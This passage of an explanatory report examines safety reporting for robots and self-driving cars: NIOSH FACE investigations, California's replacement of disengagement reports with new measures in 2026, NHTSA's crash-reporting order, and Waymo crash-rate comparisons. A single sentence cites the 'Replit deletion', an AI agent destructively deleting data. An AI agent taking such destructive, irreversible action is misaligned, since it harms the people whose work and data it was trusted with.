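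NIOSH's findings could still have shaped later editions. NIOSH set up a robotics research centre in 2017 and says it plans to contribute to updated robot standards. A member of several standards committees also helped MIFACE with its report on the 2001 death. But neither fact shows that any clause was written in response to a particular death.

The American and international standards have since largely merged. ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, traces the current R15.06 to the international standard ISO 10218. The first part of ISO 10218, published in 2006, covers robot design, and the second, published in 2011, covers installing robots in a workplace. Both parts now have 2025 editions, which A3's *Industrial Robots and Robot Systems* (2025) adopts in full as R15.06-2025. A3's committee had supplied people and advice to the international group. The American version also has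 a third part, for companies that use robots, which A3 released in January 2026 (Robotics 24/7, *A3 releases Part 3 of ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 Robot Safety Standard*, 2026).

Mobile robots have their own American standard, R15.08. Part 1, for manufacturers, dates from 2020, and ANSI notes that the 2026 reaffirmation made no technical changes. Robotics & Automation News' *A3 unveils new safety standard for industrial mobile robot systems* (2023) covers the release of Part 2, on installing the robots at a site. Part 3, for users, came out in April 2026, and A3 (2026) says it emphasises risk assessment and managing changes to the robots and their surroundings. These topics are relevant to the Washington death, but that is weak evidence that the investigation influenced the standard. R15.08 may not apply to the vehicle involved, because driverless forklifts have a separate American standard, B56.5.

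A FACE case from outside robotics has a better-documented effect. In 1994 a faulty pump electrocuted a lifeguard at a public swimming pool in New Jersey. Higgins and colleagues report that the state's FACE team sent 3,200 warning bulletins to local health departments, and that legislators later cited the bulletin to justify a bill on electrical inspections of pools. The bill became law in 1999. FACE was only one influence, because the legislators modelled the bill on an ordinance that a town had passed before the FACE report came out.

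### The limits of advice

FACE investigations established how people got past the safeguards, which the injury records could not show, and in 1984 they found that one of the safeguards had itself become a hazard. The main weakness was in how the findings were followed up. More than 16 years after NIOSH's alert, the Michigan plastics company had a new robot whose guarding did not meet the R15.06 standard. The state regulator issued no citations over the death. MIFACE explains that the regulator can use such standards as grounds for a violation, but does not routinely require employers to follow them.

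FACE also covers very few robot deaths. When the Washington team published its recommendations, Claims Journal found only two other robot deaths in the FACE database, from 1984 and 2001. FACE had apparently investigated only about one in twenty of the deaths that Layne counted. It would not have examined a fault that appeared only in the remaining deaths.

Investigations also vary in speed. The Washington report is dated 29 months after the death, too late to be much use as an urgent warning to other warehouses with similar vehicles. More staff might speed up the work, but NIOSH has recently had fewer. The Trump administration reversed deep cuts to the institute in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Reverses Deep Cuts to Safety Agency, Reinstating Hundreds* (2026). By then, about 22% of the staff had left within a year, ISHN reported. Washington's state team was still working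 that autumn, and Occupational Health & Safety's *Washington Issues Safety Alert After Three Timber Fallers Are Killed by Trees* (2026) describes one of its warnings.

Giving FACE investigators the power to issue fines would probably make employers less willing to let them in. A milder option is to require employers and manufacturers to answer each recommendation in writing, saying what they changed or why they changed nothing. Investigators could stay separate from enforcement, and regulators would know which companies had been warned and left the hazard in place.

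## California's disengagement reports and what replaced them

Companies that build self-driving cars need a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to use them on the state's public roads, so the DMV can require information that NIOSH's investigators can only request. From 2014 it required companies testing these cars to report disengagements, which are occasions when a car left autonomous mode because the technology failed or safety required it. In April 2026 the DMV replaced these reports with other measures.

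### What companies had to report

According to the legal definition in the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a disengagement was a deactivation of autonomous mode after the technology failed, or when safe operation required the test driver to take immediate manual control. In a car without a driver, it was a deactivation needed for the safety of the car, its occupants or the public. Disengagements therefore included near misses as well as events that would have ended harmlessly even if nobody had stepped in.

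Every company with a testing permit had to report once a year, whether or not its cars had a driver. The latest reports, which the DMV released in February 2026, cover December 2024 to November 2025. In those 12 months, test cars drove more than 9 million miles on California's public roads, 4.192 million of them without a driver. Thirty-six companies held permits to test with a driver in June 2026, down from a peak of 58.

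Robotaxi services that carried paying passengers did not have to report disengagements. The California DMV required these reports only under its testing rules, and it defines "deployment" as operation outside the testing programme. To get a deployment permit, a company had to certify that its cars could obey the rules of the road, so the DMV may have thought it no longer needed a record of their development.

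The exemption mattered more as these services grew. Waymo, the largest of them, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025, and by the end of that period it was providing more than a million passenger trips a month. The detailed public reports covered only experimental cars, so they left out the cars that most people were likely to encounter.

The reports were also slow. A disengagement on the first day of the latest period became public almost 15 months later.

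### Why miles per disengagement misled

A company's test miles per disengagement depend heavily on which takeovers it counted, where it tested and how cautious its drivers were, so the figure does not measure reliability alone.

Companies had to judge for themselves whether safety had required a takeover. The California DMV's own *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the old reporting duty much more broadly than the legal definition did, as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. A company that followed the legal definition would have reported fewer disengagements than one with identical cars that followed the DMV's description.

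A company could also simulate what would have happened if the driver had not stepped in, and leave out the takeovers that looked unnecessary. The new rules require companies to report system failures whatever their simulations predict.

In an invented example, company A tests in quiet suburbs. Its drivers wait to see whether the car will recover, and its engineers discard takeovers that prove harmless in simulation. Company B tests in a busy city centre. Its drivers take over at the first sign of trouble, and it reports every takeover.

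| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Test miles | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Difficult situations | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Share that the car mishandles | 2% | 0.5% |
| Situations mishandled | 20 | 50 |
| Disengagements reported | 5 | 200 |
| Miles per disengagement | 20,000 | 500 |

A looks 40 times better than B, although its car is four times as likely to mishandle a difficult situation. The reported rate combines three quantities:

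disengagements per mile = difficult situations per mile × errors per difficult situation × disengagements reported per error

B meets ten times as many difficult situations per mile, makes a quarter as many errors in each, and reports 16 times as many disengagements per error. B therefore reports 40 times as many disengagements per mile (10 × ¼ × 16). Only the number of errors per difficult situation measures how well the car drives.

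Company A could improve its figure further by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, but that would make its tests more dangerous for everyone else on the road.

### What the reports were good for

The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) states that the disengagement reports were meant to give insight into each company's activities and were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

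Residents could learn from the disengagement reports who was testing on public roads, how far the cars had driven, and where and in what conditions drivers had taken over. The mileage gave readers a measure of exposure. A year-to-year change in a company's figures could be informative if the company kept the same routes and gave its drivers the same instructions, though outsiders would have struggled to check either condition. The reports left out simulations, private roads, testing in other states and any driver assistance below Level 3.

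There is little sign that disengagement reports led the DMV to act. The Assembly's paper counts only two companies that the DMV had acted against by June 2026, and both cases followed crashes. One was Cruise, which lost its driverless permits after a 2023 crash. The other was Pony.ai, whose test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021, less than 2.5 seconds after a rounding error shut down its driving system. The DMV withdrew the permit soon after learning of the crash, and an annual summary of disengagements would have come far too late to prompt that decision.

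### The measures adopted in April 2026

When the DMV revised its rules, the industry opposed any expansion of disengagement reporting. Companies argued that drivers often disengage the system for routine reasons that reveal little about safety, and the DMV agreed. The companies had an interest in ending a measure that made them look bad, but they were right about its weaknesses.

The new rules, adopted on 28 April 2026, replace the disengagement reports with four measures:

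| Measure | What it covers | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A malfunction that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving | Testing with a driver, and deployment |
| Vehicle immobilisation | A driverless car stops in an active traffic lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely | Driverless testing, and deployment |
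| Hard braking | Braking above a set threshold in autonomous mode | Testing only |
| Miles travelled | Distance driven in autonomous mode | Testing and deployment |

Companies must also send the DMV their crash reports in the federal format, including reports on deployed cars, even if the federal government drops its own requirement.

The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires companies testing autonomous vehicles to file monthly reports, even when they have nothing to report, so the DMV can distinguish a month without failures from a missing report. These duties begin 120 days after the rules take effect. If the rules took effect on the day they were adopted, companies have been collecting the new data only since late August 2026, which is too recent to judge how useful the data will be.

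The mileage requirement fills a large gap because it covers deployed fleets. The DMV can now calculate, for example, how many immobilisations a robotaxi company has per million miles. The DMV still cannot fully adjust for the difficulty of the roads. Test companies give the coordinates of each failure to within about 11 metres, but they report mileage only as a total for each car and type of permit, so an analyst can see that ten failures happened on one street without knowing how often the cars drove there.

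"System failure" is a narrower category than "disengagement". During testing, companies must report a takeover only if the driver was responding to a malfunction. Suppose every sensor and program is working normally, but the car misjudges a cyclist's path and the driver brakes. The old definition clearly covered this takeover if safety required it. Under the new one, a company might argue that nothing had malfunctioned and not report the takeover.

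This distinction would also matter for AI agents, because a form limited to malfunctions might miss many cases like the Replit deletion, which could have happened without any malfunction.

In each system failure report, the company has to choose a type of cause, such as software, weather or construction, and write a narrative describing it in language a non-technical person can understand. The DMV can then ask for more information, including up to 30 seconds of sensor data from before the event.

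### When hard braking counts

Hard braking has a more objective trigger. A test company must report an event if the car loses at least 3 metres per second (m/s) of speed through braking at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or higher. For steady braking:

speed lost = deceleration × time

The threshold of 5 m/s² is about half the acceleration of gravity, and 3 m/s is 6.7 mph, so a car travelling at 35 mph would slow to about 28 mph. An event has to meet all the conditions:

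| Deceleration | Duration | Speed lost | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 5 s | 15 m/s | No, the braking is too gentle |
| 5.1 m/s² | 0.5 s | 2.55 m/s | No, the car loses too little speed |
| 5.1 m/s² | 0.6 s | 3.06 m/s | Yes |
| 8 m/s² | 0.4 s | 3.2 m/s | No, the braking is too short |
| 8 m/s² | 0.5 s | 4 m/s | Yes |

A computer can apply this test to the car's own data, so a company has much less discretion over what counts. The DMV raised the threshold after a first draft because it feared that reports full of harmless manoeuvres would mislead the public.

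Hard braking can still be the right decision, and a car that stops for a child can decelerate as sharply as one that stops for a shadow. Companies therefore use the form to report what kind of object the system perceived, how far away it was and how fast the car was approaching it. They can also report that the system recognised no object, which would help the DMV find cars that brake for nothing. The form has no narrative section because the DMV limited it to data that companies could collect automatically.

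The Assembly's paper connects the new measure to rear-end collisions. It cites a study that found these were 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022, and notes that federal regulators had investigated Cruise over hard braking. The 58% figure does not show that the automated cars were at fault, but unexpected braking is a plausible cause and worth measuring.

The speed limit condition reflects the same concern, since the DMV considers unexpected braking more likely to cause a collision on faster roads. The condition excludes emergency stops on 25 mph residential streets from the braking data, even when the car nearly hit a pedestrian. The data also omits all stops by deployed robotaxis.

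### Immobilised cars and the San Francisco power cut

Driverless cars had been getting stuck in traffic for years before the DMV required anyone to report it. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV knew of these incidents only from social media and the news.

Emergency calls are a poor way to count self-driving cars' unplanned stops. In January 2023, San Francisco's county transportation authority told another state regulator that these stops had blocked traffic for anything from minutes to hours. It had learned of some from emergency calls, but thought that these were a fraction of the total. Most of the reported stops happened late at night, when few people were around to notice, and many witnesses would not think of calling 911.

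A much larger failure occurred on 20 December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights and Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally to demand that the cars leave the streets. Waymo has since updated its software to handle unlit traffic signals better.

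Disengagement reports would have been no help with deployed robotaxis, which were exempt. An immobilisation report suits this kind of event better. For test cars, it records how long the car was stuck, how someone moved it, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on railway tracks. It also records whether several of the company's cars were stuck within 50 metres of each other, a sign that one fault may be affecting the whole fleet.

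The new definition may still leave out many of the 1,593 stops. A car counts as immobilised only if someone has to retrieve or drive it, but the Assembly's paper says Waymo's cars ultimately completed their trips and returned to their depot. A car that blocked a junction for ten minutes and then drove away by itself would apparently not count. Adding a time limit would capture these cases, for example by counting any unplanned stop of more than two minutes in a traffic lane.

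The DMV had already proposed the new reports in April 2025, and the legislature had required a dedicated emergency phone line in a 2024 law, so the power cut prompted neither. Robotaxi companies have had to provide the line since July 2026 and answer calls within 30 seconds.

### Police notices of noncompliance

The 2024 law also lets a police officer who sees an apparent traffic violation by a driverless car issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company. The notice confirms that the automated system was engaged and gives the alleged violation, the time and place, and the car's number plate.

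The Assembly's paper gives 1 January 2026 as the date from which officers could issue notices, but the adopted regulation and the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech both give 1 July 2026. July is almost certainly correct, because the regulation is the better authority.

*Driverless cars can now get citations* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes the notices as citations for moving violations, but they have no set penalty. The Assembly's paper adds that it is unclear what the DMV will do with them. For now, they are mainly useful as information from someone outside the company, which the disengagement reports never provided.

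The company must send a notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer believed the car's behaviour was dangerous and asked for a priority review. The officer must also send the DMV a copy if they did not stop the car. They don't have to after a traffic stop, so the DMV then depends on the company to pass on evidence against itself. Requiring officers to send a copy in every case would be a simple improvement.

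The new rules also let the DMV demand information about an incident after a credible report from another agency, the public or a publicly accessible platform. A video on social media can therefore lead to a request, and the DMV can suspend the permit of a company that does not answer.

### Restrictions short of a ban

Under the previous rules, the DMV's only formal sanctions were to suspend or revoke a permit. These were drastic responses to problems such as blocked junctions, and in August 2023 the DMV instead persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

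The DMV can now order such a reduction. It can also limit where, when and in what weather a company's cars operate, or require a human driver in some conditions. The company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has fixed the problem, and it can demand a hearing.

Restrictions can take effect immediately if there is an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the cars keep operating as before while the DMV investigates. Ordinarily, the DMV must give 15 days' notice before suspending or revoking a testing permit.

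On 11 November 2026, the DMV used its power to restrict permits and barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes two incidents that the DMV cited. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on Highway 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

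The restriction applies to both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo can still carry passengers on other streets and test on freeways with a specialist in the car. It also paused its freeway service in other states, which the DMV had no authority to order.

This was a quick response to incidents that had not hurt anyone. Waymo said the construction-zone incident involved no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). But Waymo had already told federal regulators in June about more than a dozen earlier incursions into freeway work zones, and the DMV said the company's corrective measures had not stopped the incursions.

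The new monthly reports could easily have missed both November incidents. A driverless car that enters a construction zone and keeps moving is not immobilised, has no test driver to take over, and may never brake hard. A police notice would fit the second incident better, because officers saw what the car did.

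## The federal order to report automated-driving crashes

California's powers apply only within the state, but NHTSA can make a company recall a defective vehicle anywhere in the United States. In June 2021, to help it find such defects, NHTSA issued the Standing General Order, which requires named companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems (ADS) or Level 2 driver assistance.

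### Gaps in the older reports

Vehicle manufacturers were already sending NHTSA "early warning" reports on some deaths and injuries. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, these reports did not contain enough information to find defects in automated systems. They did not identify vehicles with an ADS or Level 2 system, and they arrived only once a quarter. A manufacturer had to report a death only if someone outside the company had made a claim or alleged a defect. Companies that only operated automated cars generally did not have to report.

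Suppose a driver died in April while a Level 2 system was steering, and the family's lawyer first wrote to the manufacturer in August. NHTSA would have learned of the death from a report covering the third quarter, which would have given no sign that automation was involved. By then the car might have been scrapped, along with any data it held.

NHTSA could fill this gap without writing a regulation because federal law lets it demand reports from any person by "general or special order". This was quick, but the reporting duty is temporary, and carmakers now argue that such a broad duty needs a regulation.

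NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) quotes a court ruling that the federal safety law is meant to prevent serious injuries before they happen. Even so, the order requires companies to report only crashes. NHTSA can consider near misses it learns about in other ways.

### How a crash becomes reportable

The order applies only to companies that NHTSA has named and served with it. In May 2026 it covered 106 companies, including carmakers, robotaxi operators and suppliers of driving software. Individual owners and drivers have no duty to report. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks civil penalties.

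A company's duty to report begins when it has "notice" of a crash, which NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines broadly. A news story, a lawsuit or a customer's complaint is enough, even if the company has not checked the facts. The definition of a crash is also broad. If an automated car brakes suddenly and this allegedly makes two other cars collide, the order counts the automated car as involved even if it touched neither of them.

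A crash must be reported only if the automation was on, or someone tried and failed to switch it on, at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of it. Without this window, the data would leave out a crash in which the system switched off two seconds before impact, even though the system may have steered the car into danger.

The deadline depends on the result of the crash and the type of system:

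| Result | ADS | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 5 days | 5 days |
| Someone goes to hospital for treatment | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle strikes a vulnerable road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| An air bag deploys | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing | 5 days | Not reportable |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | Not reportable |
| Less damage, but the automated car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object | 15th of the next month | Not reportable |

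A "vulnerable road user" is anyone who is not in a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. The injury, air bag deployment or tow can involve any vehicle in the crash. The reporting triggers are broader for ADS because these systems do the whole driving task.

If a company learns something new about a crash in the five-day group, it must send an update by the 15th of the following month. This applies to nine fields on the form, including injury severity, whether the automation was on, and the narrative.

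NHTSA removes personal details from the reports and publishes them as data files, which it updates monthly. Companies can ask it to withhold three other items: the name of the software version, whether the car was within the conditions its system was designed for, and parts of the narrative. These are among the most useful items for an outsider trying to work out what failed. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, told NHTSA that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential.

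In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three more deadly crashes in which federal records listed one of Tesla's driver-assistance systems as engaged. They too questioned how much the public could learn from the redacted files. NHTSA sees the full reports, so the redactions hamper public scrutiny more than enforcement.

### What changed in June 2025

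NHTSA has amended the order three times. The latest version took effect on 16 June 2025 and is considerably lighter than the original:

| | Original order, June 2021 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious crashes | Report within one day, update on the tenth day | Report within five days |
| Level 2 crashes with only a tow | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Vulnerable road users | Reportable if one played a part in the crash, even if no vehicle hit them | Reportable if a vehicle hit one |
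| Minor ADS crashes | All reportable | Reportable if they meet the damage rules above |
| Several companies linked to one crash | Each reports it | One reports it, unless another has different information |
| New information | Update any report if the change is material | Update nine fields, in five-day reports only |
| A month without crashes | Company confirms that it has nothing to report | No report |

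To meet the one-day deadline, companies had to keep people available on weekends and holidays, yet NHTSA often did not follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted NHTSA directly after a particularly noteworthy crash, without waiting for the form. NHTSA extended the deadline to five days but no further, because evidence might disappear if it heard any later.

The order also produced duplicate reports, because a robotaxi operator and the developer of its software might both report the same crash. NHTSA found that the duplicates had little investigative value and sometimes confused staff who did not immediately realise they already knew about the crash.

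The case for dropping the "nothing to report" filings is weaker. Filing them was tedious, but they exposed missing reports, which is why California's DMV requires them under its new rules.

The new thresholds could also lower the number of reported ADS crashes after June 2025, because many minor crashes no longer have to be reported. Trends across that date are more reliable for outcomes whose reporting trigger stayed the same, such as deaths.

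### What the reports cost

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) contains its latest estimate of the annual burden on companies:

| Type of report | Reports | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2, five-day | 3,704 | 7,396 |
| Level 2, updates | 333 | 688 |
| ADS, five-day | 2,810 | 5,628 |
| ADS, updates | 112 | 268 |
| ADS, monthly | 2,615 | 5,226 |
| Setting up accounts | 0 | 2 |
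| Total | 9,574 | 19,208 |

NHTSA assumes each report takes about two hours of work, shared between engineers, managers and a lawyer. It estimates the labour cost at roughly $2.4 million a year, or about $250 per report.

NHTSA's estimate for the previous version of the order was 31,319 hours, so the estimated burden has fallen by 39%. Categories of work that NHTSA abolished account for 5,639 of the 12,111 hours cut from the estimate. The rest comes from narrower duties and from new assumptions, including that companies have become more efficient after five years of practice.

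### Objections in the 2026 consultation

NHTSA consulted the public in spring 2026 on continuing the order for three more years. It received 14 comments, most of them supportive, and left the order as it was.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers, was the main critic. It argued that NHTSA's two-hour estimate covers only the reports a manufacturer submits and omits the work of checking every crash it hears about to find out whether it is reportable. From 2018 to 2022, manufacturers sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 claims and notices a year under the early warning rules. Not all of these involved cars with driver assistance, but they give an idea of how much material companies have to review.

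NHTSA replied that many reports are straightforward and that its figures are averages, which does not answer the point about screening. But the extra work is probably modest. If each of 18,000 checks took 15 minutes, they would add 4,500 hours a year, or about 105 hours for each of the 43 manufacturers that NHTSA expects to report Level 2 crashes.

The Alliance also wanted NHTSA to drop Level 2 systems from the order. It noted that a common form of Level 2 assistance was available in roughly half of new vehicles by model year 2025, so the order will soon cover most of the market. But as these systems spread, a defect could also affect far more people. NHTSA replied that reports on Level 2 crashes had informed numerous investigations.

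It turned down several other requests:

| Request | NHTSA's reply |
|---|---|
| Shorten the 30-second window to 5 seconds, as in European rules | Drivers need time to take over and may be confused about who is in control; a change would also make old and new data harder to compare |
| Allow five business days instead of five calendar days | Five calendar days is enough, and companies can send updates later |
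| Collect near misses | This would increase the burden |
| Verify reports independently | This would delay them, and NHTSA already investigates where necessary |
| Collect mileage | The order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies |

### The plan for a permanent rule

The order will lapse in April 2028 unless NHTSA extends it or replaces it with a regulation. NHTSA had already announced plans for a regulation while the previous version was in force. According to the law firm Honigman, the agency intended to publish a proposal within the year and to consider requiring companies to report fleet sizes and miles travelled.

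In May 2026 NHTSA was still only planning to propose a rule, and Sidley's *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) found the proposal still on the department's list in July. Sidley says the rule would largely codify the existing order. It is unclear whether the rule will require mileage reporting, since NHTSA had just rejected that requirement for the order itself.

Congress might add its own reporting requirements. In late May 2026, a House committee approved a transport bill that would require operators of automated commercial vehicles to report incidents (Covington, 2026).

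### Crashes that the manufacturer never hears about

A company can report only the crashes it knows about. Robotaxi operators monitor their own fleets closely, so they usually learn of a crash quickly and in detail. Most cars with Level 2 systems belong to private owners, and some of these cars send the manufacturer little or no data after a crash.

Consumer Reports cites a federal investigation of two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed the data link to transmit information about crashes. It learned of the crash in San Antonio two weeks later, from a social media post, and of the one in Philadelphia after a month, when the investigators contacted the company.

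If deaths can take that long to come to light, Ford may never hear of some nonfatal crashes in which an air bag deployed. A rival whose cars automatically report every air bag deployment could report more crashes even if its system is safer.

Consumer Reports proposed that any manufacturer technically able to monitor its cars should be required to look for crashes. NHTSA kept its definition of notice and pointed out that the definition already covers information from any source. That reply does not address the proposal, because the definition determines what a company must do once it receives information but does not require the company to seek it.

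### A crash rate for Waymo

The order's other main gap is its lack of mileage data. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) shows how accounting for mileage can change the apparent trend, using incidents from a public AI database. The monthly number of self-driving incidents rose very slightly over time, while the number per million miles fell. Neither trend was statistically significant, and the rate is unreliable because the mileage covered only California while the incidents came from other places too.

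For robotaxis, analysts can get round the gap when a company publishes its own mileage. Waymo does so, and its fleet is also less prone to missing crashes than privately owned cars. EVwire reports Waymo's figures up to March 2026: more than 220 million miles without a human driver, and 707 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. The number of injury crashes follows from these figures:

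expected with human drivers = 707 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 862

Waymo's injury crashes = 862 − 707 ≈ 155

Waymo's rate = 155 ÷ 220 ≈ 0.70 per million miles

human rate = 862 ÷ 220 ≈ 3.9 per million miles

Because Waymo rounded the percentage, the true count could be from about 150 to 160. Chance adds more uncertainty than rounding, since a fleet with the same underlying risk could easily have had 130 or 180 crashes. The plausible range for the rate is therefore about 0.6 to 0.8, which is still far below the rate for human drivers.

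Waymo's estimates for rarer outcomes are less certain. It also reports 45 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, a 94% reduction. These figures imply that it had only about three such crashes, so a few more would change the percentage noticeably.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues used reports under the federal order to compare injury crashes over 7.14 million Waymo miles with those in human driving. They found 0.41 per million miles for Waymo and 2.80 for human drivers, a reduction of 85%. Two later papers give the study's result as 80%. Waymo's rate amounts to about three crashes over that distance, and a fourth would lower the reduction to 80%.

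### What a fair comparison needs

Most of the difficulty in comparing robotaxis with human drivers is in calculating the human crash rate. First, it has to count the same thing as the robotaxi rate. Suppose human drivers cover 100 million miles and have 100 crashes, each between two cars. That is one crash per million miles, but two crashed cars per million miles. A robotaxi company counts every crash that one of its cars is in, so the right human figure is two. Using one would make the robotaxis' crash rate look twice as high relative to the human rate as it is.

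Human drivers also leave many minor crashes unreported, whereas a robotaxi operator can detect a small bump from the car's sensors. Analysts have to correct for the missing human crashes or compare only crashes serious enough for both sides to record. People report injury crashes more consistently than scrapes, but they don't report all of them.

Since June 2025, a minor injury has not made a crash reportable under the federal order unless someone goes to hospital. If another car bumps a Waymo, causes $600 of damage and gives a passenger a sore neck, the company may not have to report it. Police records for human drivers could include the same kind of injury, so an analyst who relied only on the federal reports for robotaxis would underestimate their injury rate relative to human drivers'.

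The roads have to match as well. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), the newest peer-reviewed study of Waymo's crash rates, covers 56.7 million miles. It bases its human rates on state mileage data and police-reported crashes, and sorts the crashes into 11 types. Human Progress lists some of the results for Waymo compared with human drivers in the same areas:

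| Type of crash | Reduction |
|---|---|
| At intersections, with an injury | 96% |
| Single vehicle | 93% |
| With pedestrians | 92% |
| With cyclists | 82% |
| With motorcyclists | 82% |
| Side impact | 74% |

The breakdown makes it less likely that one kind of easy driving explains the whole result. For example, avoiding difficult junctions would probably not by itself give Waymo such a large reduction in crashes with pedestrians.

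Waymo has an interest in these results, so it is useful that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, has repeated the comparison. The institute analysed about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021–2024. It found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers had (Benzinga, *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities*, 2026). It also found 81% fewer injury crashes (Streetsblog USA, 2026), almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The institute studied many of the same miles as Waymo, so its analysis is more a check on Waymo's method than new evidence about Waymo's driving.

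The results varied widely by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but it was higher in Austin. Streetsblog USA suggests that the San Francisco figure may partly reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable to the police. Austin accounted for only 6% of Waymo's miles through the end of 2025, so that city's result probably depends on few crashes.

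An overall percentage therefore depends partly on where the cars drove. About 40% of Waymo's miles up to 2025 were in Phoenix. If Waymo drove many of those miles in San Francisco instead, its overall advantage could shrink even if its cars drove no worse in either city.

Some of Waymo's advantage might also come from having newer cars than the average driver. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study that tested this using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance, so the age of the cars evidently explains little of the difference. Claims are also useful because they come from people seeking compensation, so the count does not depend on what Waymo chose to report.

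For companies that do not publish their mileage, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead. It can include every company that reports ADS crashes under the order. The logic is as follows:

share of ADS crashes ÷ share of human crashes = relative rate for that type ÷ relative rate for all crashes

Each relative rate is the ADS crash rate divided by the human crash rate. If intersection crashes were 10% of ADS crashes and 30% of human ones, the relative rate at intersections would be a third of the overall relative rate. With that same mix of crashes, ADS cars that crashed half as often as people overall would crash a sixth as often at intersections, but ADS cars that crashed three times as often overall would crash just as often as people at intersections.

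## Investigations and recalls that followed crash reports

Crash reports go to NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, which looks for safety defects in every kind of road vehicle. NHTSA has said the office has more than 90 staff, so the office can follow up on only a fraction of what it receives.

### From a report to a recall

The office first screens incoming information. Staff compare a report with owners' complaints, warranty data, repair bulletins and earlier recalls, and judge how common and severe the problem might be. *NHTSA's Process for Issuing a Recall* explains that the agency needs no set number of reports before it investigates.

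If NHTSA staff suspect a defect, they usually open a preliminary evaluation and send the manufacturer an information request, a letter with numbered questions. Depending on the answers, NHTSA can close the case or upgrade it to an engineering analysis, a longer study that may include the agency's own vehicle tests. The manufacturer can issue a recall at any point.

| Stage | What NHTSA does | What it can compel |
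|---|---|---|
| Screening | Looks for patterns in complaints, crash reports and warranty data | Reports that companies already owe, such as those under the Standing General Order |
| Preliminary evaluation | Questions the manufacturer | Documents, data, video and written explanations |
| Engineering analysis | Tests vehicles and compares them with rivals' | The same, including from rival manufacturers |
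| Recall | Asks for a recall or, after a formal decision, orders one | A public defect report and a free remedy |
| Recall query | Checks whether the remedy works | The same information as in an evaluation |

An information request can require much more detail than a crash report. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about school buses, NHTSA demanded video starting at least 30 seconds before each incident and a rendering of the car's planned path and the movements it had predicted for other road users. Waymo also had to report how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, an exposure measure that the crash reports lack, and describe any relevant software changes it might make in the next 120 days.

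Waymo had almost seven weeks to answer. If it didn't, it faced fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million. A single continuing violation would take more than 13 years to reach that maximum, so the fines are a modest threat to a large company unless NHTSA counts many violations.

According to Honigman's *Part I Navigating NHTSA*, most recalls begin with the manufacturer's own finding, because the law requires manufacturers to decide from the information they have whether a product is defective. Companies sometimes issue a recall while disagreeing with NHTSA. Tesla said it was recalling its "Full Self-Driving" software "while not concurring with the agency's analysis" (Fortune, 2023).

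### Four cases that began with crashes

The crash of Pony.ai's test car in October 2021 led to a recall about four months later. NHTSA told the company that it believed the software was defective, and Pony.ai recalled three vehicles, the only ones that needed the fix, and corrected their code.

In December 2022, NHTSA opened an evaluation of Cruise after other vehicles rear-ended Cruise cars that had braked hard. In August 2024, Cruise recalled 1,194 cars to update their software. This case was separate from Cruise's 2023 pedestrian crash.

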